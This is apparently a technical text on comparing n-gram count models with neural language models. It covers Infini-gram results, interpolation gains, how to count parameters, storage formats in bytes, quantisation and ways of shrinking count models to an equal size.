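To predict a token, the model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and uses the counts of what followed it. After *dog on the*, which does not occur in the ten-word corpus, the model falls back to *on the* and gives *mat* a probability of 1. Unlike stupid back-off, this rule always produces probabilities that sum to 1. But it applies no smoothing, so any token not seen after that run gets a probability of zero.

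*Infini-gram* reports that its model predicted 47% of tokens correctly, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. Both models used the Pile, which had 360 billion tokens after filtering, rather than the paper's full 5 trillion tokens. A prediction counted as correct if the model assigned the actual token a probability above 0.5. Accuracy rose with the length of the match and exceeded 75% for matches of 15 tokens or more. The model was good at completing long words, common phrases and names, but poor at predicting how a name begins.

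This kind of accuracy is a poor guide to perplexity. For more than half of the test tokens, the matching run had only one continuation in the corpus, and that continuation was correct 75% of the time. The other 25% of the time, the count model gave the actual token a probability of zero, and a single zero makes perplexity infinite. *Infini-gram* therefore reports no perplexity for the count model alone.

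Suppose we remove the zero probabilities by giving the one known continuation a probability of 0.75 and spreading the rest evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The average loss on these tokens is then 4.6 bits, a perplexity of about 23. Another model might be right equally often but spread the remaining 25% over ten plausible tokens that always include the actual one. Its loss would be 1.6 bits, a perplexity of about 3. Both models have an accuracy of 75%, but the second is far better at separating plausible alternatives from implausible ones. Accuracy on long matches is also high partly because text that repeats fifteen earlier tokens is often a quotation, a standard phrase or code, which a neural network would also predict easily.

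*Infini-gram* reports perplexities only for mixtures of its n-gram counts with a neural network, using weights tuned on validation text. The networks below share a tokenizer, so their perplexities are comparable.

| Network | Trained on the Pile | Perplexity alone | Mixed with counts from the Pile | Bits saved per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | Yes | 14.08 | 10.79 | 0.38 |
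| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | Yes | 8.61 | 7.36 | 0.23 |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | Yes | 6.51 | 5.85 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | No | 14.61 | 9.93 | 0.56 |

GPT-2 gained more than twice as much as the similarly sized GPT-Neo, probably because the Pile counts added new text as well as a new method. In other combinations, such as *The COUNT*, some of the gain may also come from new text whenever the counts cover more text than the network trained on. For the three networks trained on the Pile, the gain can't come from extra documents. They had trained on slightly more text than the counts covered, since the filter for test overlap applied only to the counts. These networks therefore failed to retain or use some of the predictive information in their training text.

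That conclusion doesn't mean counting is more efficient. The index for the Pile takes up about 2.5 terabytes, while GPT-J's weights take up about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A model that can look up its entire training text has an obvious advantage in reproducing it. Comparing models with the same training text but different amounts of storage can show what information the text contains and how much of it a neural network failed to learn, but not which model makes better use of a given amount of storage.

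The gains may also be smaller on new text. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, adding counts from the Pile and a second corpus closed 23% of the gap to a perfect perplexity of 1 on the Pile's test set. On Wikipedia articles written after both corpora were complete, the same kind of mixture closed only 0 to 6%, depending on the month. Choosing the weights separately for each token, according to the length and frequency of the match, raised the gain on these articles to between 3 and 20%. The gains may have been larger on the Pile because the filter missed some overlap with its test set, or because encyclopedia articles benefit less than the Pile's mixture of emails, code and other text.

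### Comparing networks with counts of their own training text

Fast indexes also let researchers check how closely a network's predictions follow the counts in its training text. Michaelov and colleagues used *Infini-gram* to get counts from the Pile for Pythia and from OpenWebText, a smaller web corpus, for their other models. They examined 1,418 checkpoints saved during training, including some from two non-transformer architectures. Because the tokenizers differed, they counted words and tested only those that were a single token for every model. They also excluded any test sentence that occurred in either corpus.

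The networks' predictions first came to resemble plain word frequencies. Their match with bigrams then peaked, followed by their match with trigrams and longer n-grams, while the match with word frequency declined. Later in training the changes slowed. The order was the same for all three architectures and for models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which suggests that it comes from next-token prediction and not from the design of the transformer.

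Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, also compared Pythia with n-gram counts from the Pile, and related the results to how long people look at each word when reading. The models generally fit reading times best when their predictions were most similar to n-gram probabilities. For bigrams and trigrams, this similarity peaked at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Further training made the models better at predicting text but less similar to short n-grams, so these counts don't capture everything a network does by the end of training.

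Even here, the text is not fully matched until training ends. By step 1,000, a Pythia model has been trained on about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the Pile, but the n-gram counts cover the whole corpus. This makes little difference for frequent words and pairs, because 2 billion tokens give nearly the same ratios as the full corpus. But rare 5-grams may not have appeared in the network's training text yet. The mismatch could therefore explain part of the delay before networks resemble longer n-gram models. Counting n-grams only in the text used up to each checkpoint would remove the mismatch.

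The effect of model size is less clear. Jacobs and Grobol found that larger Pythia models' predictions correlated less with 5-gram scores, but they took their counts from Wikipedia and used GPT-2's tokenizer instead of Pythia's. Michaelov and colleagues used counts from the Pile and also found that larger models moved further away from short n-grams. For longer n-grams, however, small and large models ended up with about the same correlation, and 5-gram probability had more weight in explaining the larger models' predictions once they accounted for word frequency.

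Back-off may explain the disagreement. Jacobs and Grobol used short sentence openings that psychologists had written for experiments, and many of the resulting 5-grams probably never occur in Wikipedia. Back-off scores those using shorter n-grams. Consistent with this, their 5-gram scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with word frequency. If back-off is the explanation, both studies found that the influence of short n-grams declines as models grow. This could be tested by repeating the experiment with Pythia's tokenizer and n-gram counts from the Pile, and reporting the results separately for each length of history found.

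Nguyen also took n-gram counts from the transformer's own training text, and found that how often the n-gram rules agreed with the transformer depended strongly on the kind of text. On Wikipedia, the best rule, chosen afterwards for each prediction, matched the transformer's top token 68% of the time, about ten points less than on the children's stories.

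## Counting parameters and stored entries

Models trained on the same text can still differ in size, so people often match the number of parameters as well. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reports that a recurrent network beat a Kneser–Ney 5-gram model while using only 2% as many parameters. A parameter in a network is one trained number, but count models have no agreed equivalent, so the percentage depends on what one counts as a parameter in the 5-gram model.

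### What could count as a parameter

The bigram model of the ten-word corpus has 15 entries, 7 for the distinct words and 8 for bigrams, out of 7 × 7 = 49 possible. Six of the words also occur as a history, and each of these needs a back-off weight, so the model stores 21 numbers in total.

The 5-gram model in the 2% comparison comes from *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013). Their training text has 0.83 billion words of English, with a vocabulary of 793,471. They list 1.13 billion parameters for stupid back-off, which uses one back-off constant for the whole model, and 1.76 billion for Kneser–Ney. The additional 0.63 billion in Kneser–Ney are presumably back-off weights for n-grams that begin longer ones.

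| What counts as a parameter | Bigram model of the ten-word corpus | 5-gram model of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible n-gram of the full length | 49 | About 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Every stored entry | 15 | 1.13 billion |
| Every stored number, including back-off weights | 21 | 1.76 billion |

If the 2% is a share of 1.76 billion numbers, the network had about 35 million weights. That is 3% of the number of entries and a negligible fraction of the number of possible 5-grams.

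A count model stores only n-grams that occur in its training text, so the number of possible n-grams is a poor measure of its size. Svete and colleagues put their largest count model at around 10⁴⁸ parameters because it used n-grams of 20 symbols from an alphabet of 256. They trained it on roughly 2 million symbols, so it can't have had more than about 40 million entries. The numbers stored in a count model are the closest equivalent of a network's weights, so a parameter match should use them. Counting entries is good enough for comparing two count models that use the same smoothing.

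### Three sizes for one bigram model

GPT-2's tokenizer has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257² ≈ 2.53 billion possible bigrams. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, so a table with a cell for every bigram would have about 20 times as many cells as the model has weights.

A table that stores only the bigrams that occur in the training text may be much smaller than the network. Each training token adds at most one new bigram, so a corpus of 10 million tokens produces at most 10 million entries, about 8% of GPT-2's 124 million weights. A corpus needs at least 124 million tokens to contain 124 million distinct bigrams, and in practice far more, because common pairs repeat.

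A bigram model can also work without a table of pairs. Each token gets two vectors of 768 numbers, the size used in GPT-2 small, with one vector for its role as the history and the other for its role as the next token. The score of a pair is the dot product of the first token's history vector and the second token's next-token vector, and a softmax over all possible next tokens turns the scores into probabilities. This is a factorised table of rank 768, and it has 2 × 50,257 × 768 ≈ 77 million parameters, whatever the size of the corpus.

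A bigram model has 2.53 billion parameters as a full table, at most one entry per training token (plus the single-word entries) if it stores only the pairs seen in training, or 77 million parameters if the table is factorised. The factorised version can't reproduce every possible table, because all its predictions share the same 77 million parameters. This sharing also lets it give sensible probabilities to pairs that weren't in the training text.

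### How entries grow with the corpus

Two published collections of English n-grams from the web each cover about a trillion tokens. The Linguistic Data Consortium distributes Google's as *Web 1T 5-gram Version 1*. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) present the other in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*.

| | Google, with cutoffs | Common Crawl, no cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.02 trillion | 0.98 trillion |
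| Single words | 14 million | 2.6 billion |
| Bigrams | 315 million | 15.3 billion |
| Trigrams | 977 million | 61.9 billion |
| 4-grams | 1.31 billion | 156.8 billion |
| 5-grams | 1.18 billion | 263.7 billion |
| All | 3.8 billion | 500.3 billion |

The Common Crawl collection has about 130 times as many entries as Google's, partly because Google dropped n-grams that occurred fewer than 40 times and replaced words that occurred fewer than 200 times with the unknown symbol. Buck and colleagues also removed repeated lines, about 80% of the English data, before counting. Their trillion tokens therefore contain less repetition than Google's, which accounts for some of the difference. They also point out that Google's collection is unsuitable for Kneser–Ney smoothing, which needs the full counts even if the builder later prunes the model.

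Without a cutoff, longer n-grams soon outnumber shorter ones. The Common Crawl corpus has one distinct bigram for every 64 tokens, but more than one distinct 5-gram for every four tokens. With Google's cutoff of 40 occurrences, there are fewer 5-grams than 4-grams, because long sequences rarely occur that often.

The Common Crawl corpus has almost 1,200 times as much text as the benchmark, which has 0.83 billion words, and yields about 440 times as many entries. Corpus size alone doesn't determine the number of entries. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) reports models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, with up to 300 billion n-grams, fewer than Buck and colleagues obtained from half as much text.

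A neural network that matches an n-gram model's parameter count at one corpus size will not match it at another. A network with 1.76 billion weights has as many parameters as the benchmark's Kneser–Ney model, but the same kind of count model trained on the Common Crawl corpus has at least 280 times as many. A paper that reports a parameter match should state the corpus size, the order n and any cutoff.

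Pruning the count model can restore the match, but the result then depends on the smoothing method. When Chelba and colleagues cut their 5-gram models from 1.1 billion n-grams to 15 million, perplexity rose from 67.6 to 243.2 with Kneser–Ney, but only from 79.9 to 127.5 with Katz smoothing, an older back-off method. Chelba (2017), in *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data*, warns that Kneser–Ney degrades very fast when a model is pruned below 10% of its original size.

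The *San Francisco* example suggests why. The low single-word probability that Kneser–Ney gives *Francisco* works only while the table contains *San Francisco*. If pruning removes that entry, the model falls back on the low probability even after *San*, although it was meant for other histories. Anyone who prunes a count model to match a network should therefore try several smoothing methods at the final size.

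### Why one entry is not worth one weight

Even when the number of stored n-grams exactly matches the number of neural parameters, the two affect predictions differently. The entry for a 5-gram affects predictions only after one history of four words. Entries for shorter n-grams contribute when the model backs off, but only after histories with the same ending. A weight in a transformer layer affects the prediction after every history, so training on one sentence changes what the network predicts after others.

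Reading a count model also takes very few of its numbers. Bertoldi (2010), in *IRSTLM Toolkit*, works through two examples with a trigram model. For an exclamation mark after *hello world*, the model finds the trigram and reads one stored log-probability. There is no entry for an exclamation mark after *hello guys*, so it adds up three numbers:

−0.0312 (back-off weight of *hello guys*) − 0.1555 (back-off weight of *guys*) − 2.8838 (the exclamation mark alone) = −3.07

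These are base-10 logarithms, so the probability is about 0.00085. A 5-gram model needs at most five such numbers to compute the probability of one token. GPT-2 uses nearly all of its 124 million weights to do this, because it has to score the whole vocabulary before it can normalise.

Many entries are also singletons, n-grams that occurred only once. *Machine Translation* (Koehn, 2018) gives figures for bigrams in Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings.

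| Times seen in training text | Number of bigrams | Average occurrences in test text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 billion | 0.00016 |
| 1 | 1,132,844 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 263,611 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 123,615 | 2.34 |

Singletons are of some use, since each appeared in the test text about 0.5 times on average. Multiplying the columns gives about 0.5 million test occurrences for all the singletons and 1.2 million for the bigrams with no entry. The singletons therefore took up over a million entries but covered less of the test text than the unseen bigrams, which a model has to handle through smoothing.

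Longer n-grams are even less likely to be useful. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* reports that, in its Penn Treebank experiment, 81% of the bigrams in the test text had occurred in the training text, but only 8.6% of the 5-grams and 2.0% of the 9-grams. Adding long n-grams can therefore make a count model much larger while barely changing its predictions. A network with the same number of parameters as such a model looks more efficient than it would against a count model with carefully chosen entries.

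### Total, active and embedding parameters

Some neural networks also use only part of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token through a few of many parallel blocks. The model's total parameters are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token. A count model is an extreme case, storing perhaps 500 billion entries and using at most a handful for each token.

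A network's total parameter count is the right figure for testing the density claim, that a network holds no more predictive information per parameter than counts do, because weights that are idle for one token still hold information for another. Active parameters mainly measure compute. Comparing a network's active parameters with all the entries of a count model favours the network.

GPT-2 small has 50,257 × 768 ≈ 39 million weights in its token vectors, also called embeddings. These make up 31% of its total, and the model uses the same vectors for input and output. Leaving them out makes sense when estimating the arithmetic in the layers, but a test of density should include them, because they contain much of what the network has learned about individual tokens and because the count model's total includes its single-word entries.

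With a large vocabulary, counting or excluding the token vectors can greatly change the result. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* trained an LSTM on the One Billion Word Benchmark and restricted its history to four words, as in a 5-gram model. Each word had an input vector and an output vector of 128 numbers each. Across the benchmark's vocabulary, these vectors contain about 203 million weights, while the recurrent layer's dimensions imply only about 2.4 million. The LSTM had a perplexity of 70, compared with 68 for the Kneser–Ney model, which stored 1.76 billion numbers. The LSTM used about a ninth as many numbers if the token vectors are counted, but less than a seven-hundredth as many if they are excluded.

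A second recurrent layer lowered the LSTM's perplexity to 68. By the same arithmetic, the layer roughly doubled the number of weights outside the token vectors but added only about 1% to the total. Reporting the count both with and without token vectors avoids ambiguity about how much the model grew.

### Synthetic languages with and without shared parameters

The important difference between entries and weights is that weights are shared across contexts, and Svete and colleagues tested the effect of this sharing directly. They generated artificial languages from n-gram models, so each symbol depended only on the previous n − 1 symbols. For each setting, they created five random languages and drew 50,000 training strings and 30,000 separate test strings from each. The strings averaged about 40 symbols.

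In the languages with arbitrary probabilities, the probabilities after each history were drawn at random, independently of every other history. In the languages with shared parameters, every symbol had a vector of 16 numbers, and one matrix turned the vectors of the last n − 1 symbols into probabilities for the next symbol. Similar histories therefore gave similar probabilities for the next symbol.

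Svete and colleagues compared several learners:

- Count models without smoothing or with one of three smoothing methods, which did not include Kneser–Ney.
- Transformers with the GPT-2 architecture and between 500,000 and 4 million weights.
- Neural n-gram models, small networks with 400,000 to 1.5 million weights that see only a fixed number of preceding symbols.

The table gives the excess loss per string for the best version of each learner. Excess loss is the learner's loss minus the loss of the model that generated the language.

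| Probabilities | n | Symbols in alphabet | Counts | Neural n-gram | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 6 | 8 | 3.0 | 60.9 | 67.1 |
| Arbitrary | 6 | 12 | 17.3 | 79.8 | 78.0 |
| Arbitrary | 6 | 16 | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Shared | 6 | 8 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Shared | 6 | 16 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Shared | 4 | 256 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Shared | 8 | 256 | 67.6 | 9.1 | 16.9 |
| Shared | 12 | 256 | 89.9 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

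When the probabilities were arbitrary, the count model easily beat the transformer at n = 6. With eight symbols, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 histories of five symbols, each with seven probabilities that can vary freely, so about 229,000 numbers describe the language. Even the smallest transformer had twice as many weights, so a lack of parameters doesn't explain why it did worse. What it learned about one history didn't help with another, and could even interfere. The count model stored each history separately, with an average of about 60 training symbols for each. With 16 symbols, there are more than a million histories and only about two training symbols for each, and the count model did badly too.

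The transformer might have done better with more training, since Svete and colleagues stopped after ten passes and used one learning rate throughout. On simpler arbitrary languages, with n = 2, the transformer did about as well as counting.

With shared parameters, the transformer clearly beat counting at n = 8 and n = 12. About 11,000 numbers describe the language in the table's last row, but it allows about 3 × 10²⁶ histories, and almost none of the histories in the test strings would have occurred in training. Counting had a small lead over the transformer at n = 4 and with small alphabets, where the training strings covered most histories well enough. The neural n-gram model beat both in every setting in the table with shared parameters. It had no more weights than the transformers, but its structure was closer to that of the language.

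Svete and colleagues also tried languages with less sharing, in which each symbol had separate weights at each position. At n = 12 with 256 symbols, the transformer's lead over counting shrank from 56 to 24.

A parameter match therefore tests whether how a model shares its parameters suits the text. If a neural network predicts better than an n-gram model of equal size, different histories in that text have enough in common for shared weights to help. This doesn't show that a weight can hold more information than a stored entry, because a network with the same number of weights could predict worse than the n-gram model on text made up of unrelated facts about particular sequences.

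Natural language has both kinds of material, and the balance depends on the length of the history. On the One Billion Word Benchmark, the single-layer LSTM with four words of history about tied with Kneser–Ney. The LSTM's perplexity fell to 54 with eight words and to 49 with twelve. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) reports that Kneser–Ney's perplexity on the same benchmark fell only from 67.6 to 62.9 when n rose from 5 to 8. This fits the synthetic results, since long histories rarely repeat exactly and a model has to learn about them from similar ones.

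### Mixtures count in full

The parameter count of an interpolated model includes all the parameters of each component, whatever its weight. The best mixture in Chelba and colleagues' paper had a perplexity of 43.8, compared with 51.3 for the best single model. It combined a Kneser–Ney model with 1.76 billion parameters, a stupid back-off model with 1.13 billion, and two recurrent networks with about 20 billion each. The Kneser–Ney model had a weight of only 0.06, but the mixture still needed all its parameters. The mixture therefore had about 43 billion parameters, roughly twice as many as the best single model.

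Chelba and colleagues trained each of those recurrent networks together with a model of 9-gram features, so the result and the parameter total describe the combined model, not the network alone. The rounded total stayed at 20 billion when the network grew from 256 to 1,024 units, so most of the parameters probably belong to the n-gram features.

N-gram models often get small weights in such mixtures. *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021) mixed a strong neural model with unigram, bigram and trigram models, and perplexity was lowest when the n-gram share was small. The weight measures how much a model influences the prediction, not how much it stores. So when *Infini-gram* mixes a GPT-Neo network with counts from the Pile, the mixture stores more than the network's 125 million parameters. If two parts of a mixture use the same stored numbers, those numbers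 count once.

A mixture should also be compared with a single model of the same total size, because adding parameters to one model might have helped just as much. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* mixed a Kneser–Ney 5-gram model with a 5-gram model estimated with the paper's own method. Perplexity fell from 67.6 to 66.5, but a single Kneser–Ney 6-gram model reached 64.3.

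## Measuring and equalising storage in bytes

Models with the same number of parameters can have very different file sizes, because file size also depends on the storage format. Williams and colleagues saved a Kneser–Ney 5-gram model, trained on 8 billion words, in two formats. The text version, which lists every n-gram with its probability and back-off weight, takes up 362 GB. The trie version, a tree in which n-grams with words in common share storage, takes up 69 GB. A 100 GB neural network would be smaller than the text version but larger than the trie.

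### Where a count model's bytes go

An entry must identify its n-gram and store its values, and most of the possible savings are in how it identifies the n-gram. Heafield's *KenLM* gives exact storage formulas for two formats in the software library of the same name, which is widely used for count models.

The faster format is a hash table. It replaces the words of each n-gram with a 64-bit number computed from them, and stores this number with a 32-bit probability and a 32-bit back-off weight. By default, the table has 1.5 slots per entry to keep collisions rare during lookups, so each entry takes 24 bytes. N-grams of the maximum length have no back-off weight and take 18 bytes.

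In the trie, an entry holds the number of only one of its words, because its place in the tree identifies the others. It also holds the two values and a pointer to the longer n-grams that extend it. Each of these gets only as many bits as it needs. *Europarl*, the corpus of parliamentary proceedings, makes a good example, because *Handling Massive N-Gram Datasets Efficiently* lists its n-grams by length: 304,579 single words and 101 million entries in all, up to 5-grams. A word number then takes 19 bits and a pointer 25 or 26. Heafield's formulas give these sizes:

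| | Hash table | Trie | Trie with 8-bit values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 4-gram | 192 bits | 108 bits | 61 bits |
| One 5-gram | 144 bits | 50 bits | 27 bits |
| Whole model | 2.18 GB | 1.06 GB | 0.59 GB |
| Average per entry | 21.5 bytes | 10.4 bytes | 5.9 bytes |

*Handling Massive N-Gram Datasets Efficiently* measured 21.5 bytes per entry for the hash table, as the formula predicts, but only 4.6 for the trie with 8-bit values, probably because the trie also used pointer compression. The KenLM documentation describes this as an option that saves memory but slows down lookups.

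Pauls and Klein (2011), in *Faster and Smaller N-Gram Language Models*, show how far this can go without losing anything. They stored Google's collection of almost 4 billion n-grams, with counts, in several ways:

1. The most compact format of SRILM, an older toolkit, would need 116 GB, or 33 bytes per n-gram, largely because it uses full 64-bit memory addresses as pointers.
2. A sorted list needs 37 GB. Each entry consists of the last word and the position of the n-gram formed by the words before it. The largest count would take 37 bits to write out, but the collection has only about 770,000 different counts, so a 20-bit reference to a list of them is enough.
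3. Sorting puts all n-grams with the same last word next to each other. Storing the range for each word once, instead of the word in every entry, cuts the total to 23 GB.
4. Neighbouring entries also have similar positions. For 5-grams, the median difference from one to the next is about 50, so storing differences takes far fewer bits. This brings the total to 10.2 GB, or less than 3 bytes per n-gram, but the program has to decode part of a block for each lookup.

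*Handling Massive N-Gram Datasets Efficiently* saves more space by using the fact that few words can follow a given word. In the ten-word corpus *the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept*, only *cat* and *mat* follow *the*, so identifying *mat* in *on the mat* takes one bit instead of the three needed to choose from all seven distinct words. With this method, the Europarl model takes 2.9 bytes per entry, less than a seventh of the hash table's size. Each entry includes an 8-bit probability and an 8-bit back-off weight.

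### Storing the text instead of the table

A compressed index stores no entries. The FM-index starts from the same sorted list of positions as a suffix array, but keeps only the token before each position. For the ten-word corpus, the sorted list is 7, 2, 9, 6, 4, 3, 10, 1, 8, 5, and the tokens before those positions are *mat, the, the, the, sat, cat, cat,* (start of text)*, and, on*. Sorting brings equal tokens together because words that begin similar passages tend to follow similar words, and runs of equal tokens compress well.

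The program can still count n-grams from the index by working backwards. To count *the cat*, it looks up *cat* in the sorted list and finds it at places 2 and 3. Both places store the token *the*, so the count is 2. For longer n-grams, the program repeats the step for each additional word on the left.

Shareghi, Petri and colleagues built a modified Kneser–Ney model on such an index in *Fast, Small and Exact* (2016) and compared it with KenLM's trie. On 5.54 billion tokens of German web text, a 10-gram model took 277 GiB of memory in KenLM and 27 GiB with the index (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). The perplexities differed by less than 0.003. The index hardly grows with n, because it contains the whole text and the program computes most probabilities on request. Once loaded, the indexed model was about five times slower than KenLM's faster setting.

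*Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) reports an FM-index for web text that takes 7% of the space of a standard suffix array index and has been used to index 83 TB. That system searches for exact matches and does not store smoothed probabilities, so its size is not directly comparable with that of a finished language model.

### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits and works for both n-gram and neural models. KenLM sorts the probabilities for each n-gram length, divides them into equal-sized groups and replaces each value with its group's average. With 8 bits there are up to 256 groups. Heafield tested the effect on French–English translation using BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The exact model scored 27.24, the 8-bit version 27.22 and the 4-bit version 27.09. The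 8-bit version cut the whole translation program's memory use from 12.2 GB to 8.4 GB. The 4-bit version cut it only to 7.7 GB, because by then most of the memory held things other than the quantised values.

Rounding can also happen unnoticed. The sizes Pauls and Klein reported for one translation model depended partly on an accidental rounding to 12 bits, according to a note on the project page of their software, Berkeley LM.

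A neural network's file size is roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, takes 496 MB at 32 bits, 248 MB at 16 and 62 MB at 4. The 4-bit figure is slightly too low in practice, because groups of weights usually share a scale factor that must also be stored. If every 32 weights share a 16-bit factor, the average is 4.5 bits per weight, or 70 MB in total.

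The minimum number of bits needed depends on the weights and the compression method. In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) compressed only each model's learned n-gram tables. Some recent transformers use the last few tokens to look up trained vectors in such tables.

| Model | Table before | Table at about 2 bits | Average score before | After | With the table removed |
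|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 202.7 GB | 50.7 GB | 79.8 | 79.9 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 102.4 GB | 13.4 GB | 75.6 | 75.5 | 72.4 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 62.8 GB | 8.1 GB | 68.2 | 67.3 | 30.5 |

Some losses don't show in the average scores. LongCat's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 68.9 to 63.4. Simple rounding to 2 bits also left DeepSeek's average almost unchanged, at 79.7, but across the three models Han and colleagues' method changed the predicted probabilities 41 to 63% less than simple rounding did. Anyone matching bytes should therefore measure both models' loss on held-out text again after quantising. A small rounding error in the weights doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Han and colleagues got better predictions by restoring each vector's original length than by choosing the scale that minimised the error.

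### File size or information content

A 16-bit weight may hold less than 16 bits of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated how much a weight can hold by training transformers on random token sequences. These sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorising them. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights doubled the file size but raised the estimate only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

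At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest GPT-2 could memorise about 56 MB. The 5-gram model of the One Billion Word Benchmark has 1.13 billion entries, so this capacity is about 0.4 bits per entry. The network could not hold that table as a list of separate entries, even though its file, at 32 bits per parameter, has more than 3 bits per entry. This is evidence against the literal claim that the network is only a more compact way to store the counts. A looser version of the claim could still be true, because a table of counts has many regularities and a network could store those instead.

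The table's file size also overstates how much information it contains. A short program can rebuild all the counts from the corpus, so the table can't contain more information than the corpus and the program together. The FM-index comes much closer to that limit than a trie does. For the German model, the FM-index takes up 27 GiB, less than the 32 GiB of raw text, while the 10-gram trie is more than eight times the size of the text.

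File size is the right measure when storage is scarce, as on a phone. It also suits the density claim, that a network holds no more predictive information per byte than counts do, provided both are compressed with equal effort. Measured capacity is better for claims about what a network could have stored. But the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a limit on memorising random data. It does not measure how useful the stored information is for prediction, or imply that a trained network will still work if its weights are cut to 3.6 bits each.

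### Bytes per word of training text

Dividing a count model's size by the length of its training text shows how fast the model grows. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (Baltescu, 2016) reports a 12 GB quantised 5-gram trie built from 2.05 billion words. *KenLM* (Heafield, Guo and colleagues, 2014) gives 5.5 TB for the 500 billion entries of the Common Crawl collection, or 2.4 TB with quantised values.

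| Count model | Training tokens | Size | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareghi and colleagues, 10-gram trie | 5.54 billion | 277 GiB | 54 |
| Williams and colleagues, 5-gram text file | 8 billion | 362 GB | 45 |
| The same model as a trie | 8 billion | 69 GB | 8.6 |
| Suffix array in *Infini-gram* | 1.4 trillion | 10 TB | 7 |
| Baltescu, quantised 5-gram trie | 2.05 billion | 12 GB | 5.9 |
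| Heafield and colleagues, Common Crawl 5-grams | 0.98 trillion | 5.5 TB | 5.6 |
| Shareghi and colleagues, compressed index | 5.54 billion | 27 GiB | 5.2 |
| Heafield, quantised trie, rare n-grams dropped | 834 million | 1.59 GB | 1.9 |
| Pauls and Klein, Google's counts with cutoffs | 1.02 trillion | 10.2 GB | 0.01 |

The Common Crawl row uses the token count that Buck and colleagues published for the collection. Heafield and colleagues give 1.8 trillion tokens for the same entries, perhaps counted before duplicate lines were removed. Using their count, the row would show 3.1 bytes per token.

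Compact models that keep all their n-grams mostly need 5 to 9 bytes per token. The two lowest figures result from excluding rare n-grams. Heafield's model omits trigrams and longer n-grams that occurred only once, and Google's collection omits n-grams that occurred fewer than 40 times.

The number of bytes per word also falls slowly as a corpus grows, because more of its n-grams are repeats. Baltescu built smaller models from random samples of the same text. Dividing each model's size by the expected number of words gives 10.4 bytes per word for a 1% sample, 8.3 for a 10% sample and 5.9 for the whole corpus. A hundred times as much text therefore made the model only 56 times as large.

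The smallest GPT-2 takes up 248 MB at 16 bits per weight, however much text it trains on. By Baltescu's figures, an unpruned 5-gram model reaches that size when trained on about 25 million words. With much more text, matching the two in bytes requires shrinking the 5-gram model or enlarging the network.

### Ways to reach equal size

Enlarging the network is rarely practical. It would need about 34 billion 16-bit weights to match the 69 GB of the 5-gram trie, which is more than four weights for each word of training text. Training it would take many passes over that text, and it would probably overfit. Most comparisons shrink the count model instead, and each way of shrinking it affects the result differently.

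| Method | What the count model loses | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Count cutoff | N-grams below a minimum frequency | Weakens it on rare names and phrases |
| Entropy pruning | N-grams whose removal changes the predictions least | Small at first, but severe for heavily pruned Kneser–Ney |
| Lower order | All n-grams above a certain length | Small for small corpora, larger for big ones |
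| Quantisation | Precision of the stored values | Very small at 8 bits |
| Less text | Everything in the omitted text | The models no longer share their training text |

Quantisation should come first, because it does little harm to the model's predictions. The builder can then prune the model, after computing the smoothing from the full counts. Entropy pruning is usually better than a plain count cutoff, because it keeps a rare n-gram if the shorter history would give a very different probability, and drops a frequent one if the shorter history predicts it almost as well.

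However, Chelba, Brants and colleagues found in *Study on Interaction between Entropy Pruning and Kneser-Ney Smoothing* (2010) that aggressive pruning severely degrades Kneser–Ney models and increases speech recognition errors. Katz smoothing held up much better when Chelba and colleagues pruned their benchmark models, so if a neural network beats a heavily pruned Kneser–Ney model, the choice of smoothing may be the reason.

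How much a lower n-gram order raises perplexity depends on the training corpus. Shareghi and colleagues tested their German models on news articles. When the models were trained on 55 million tokens of parliamentary proceedings, going from 5-grams to trigrams raised perplexity from 973 to 1,005, or 0.05 bits per word. With 2.56 billion tokens of mostly news text, it rose from 159 to 212, or 0.41 bits. Going from 10-grams to 5-grams on the same news text added only 0.07 bits, so dropping to 5-grams is a good first step when a 10-gram trie is too large.

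Using less text is the simplest method, but its results are the hardest to interpret. In the same experiments, each halving of the German web text raised the 5-gram model's perplexity by 11 to 13%. A model trained on 37 million tokens of news had a perplexity of 494, lower than the 516 of a model trained on 173 million tokens of web text. Selecting text that resembles the test set could therefore give a better model in about a fifth of the space. A random sample underestimates how well n-gram counts can perform with a given number of bytes, so a test of density allows such selection.

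### Networks and counts in a translation system

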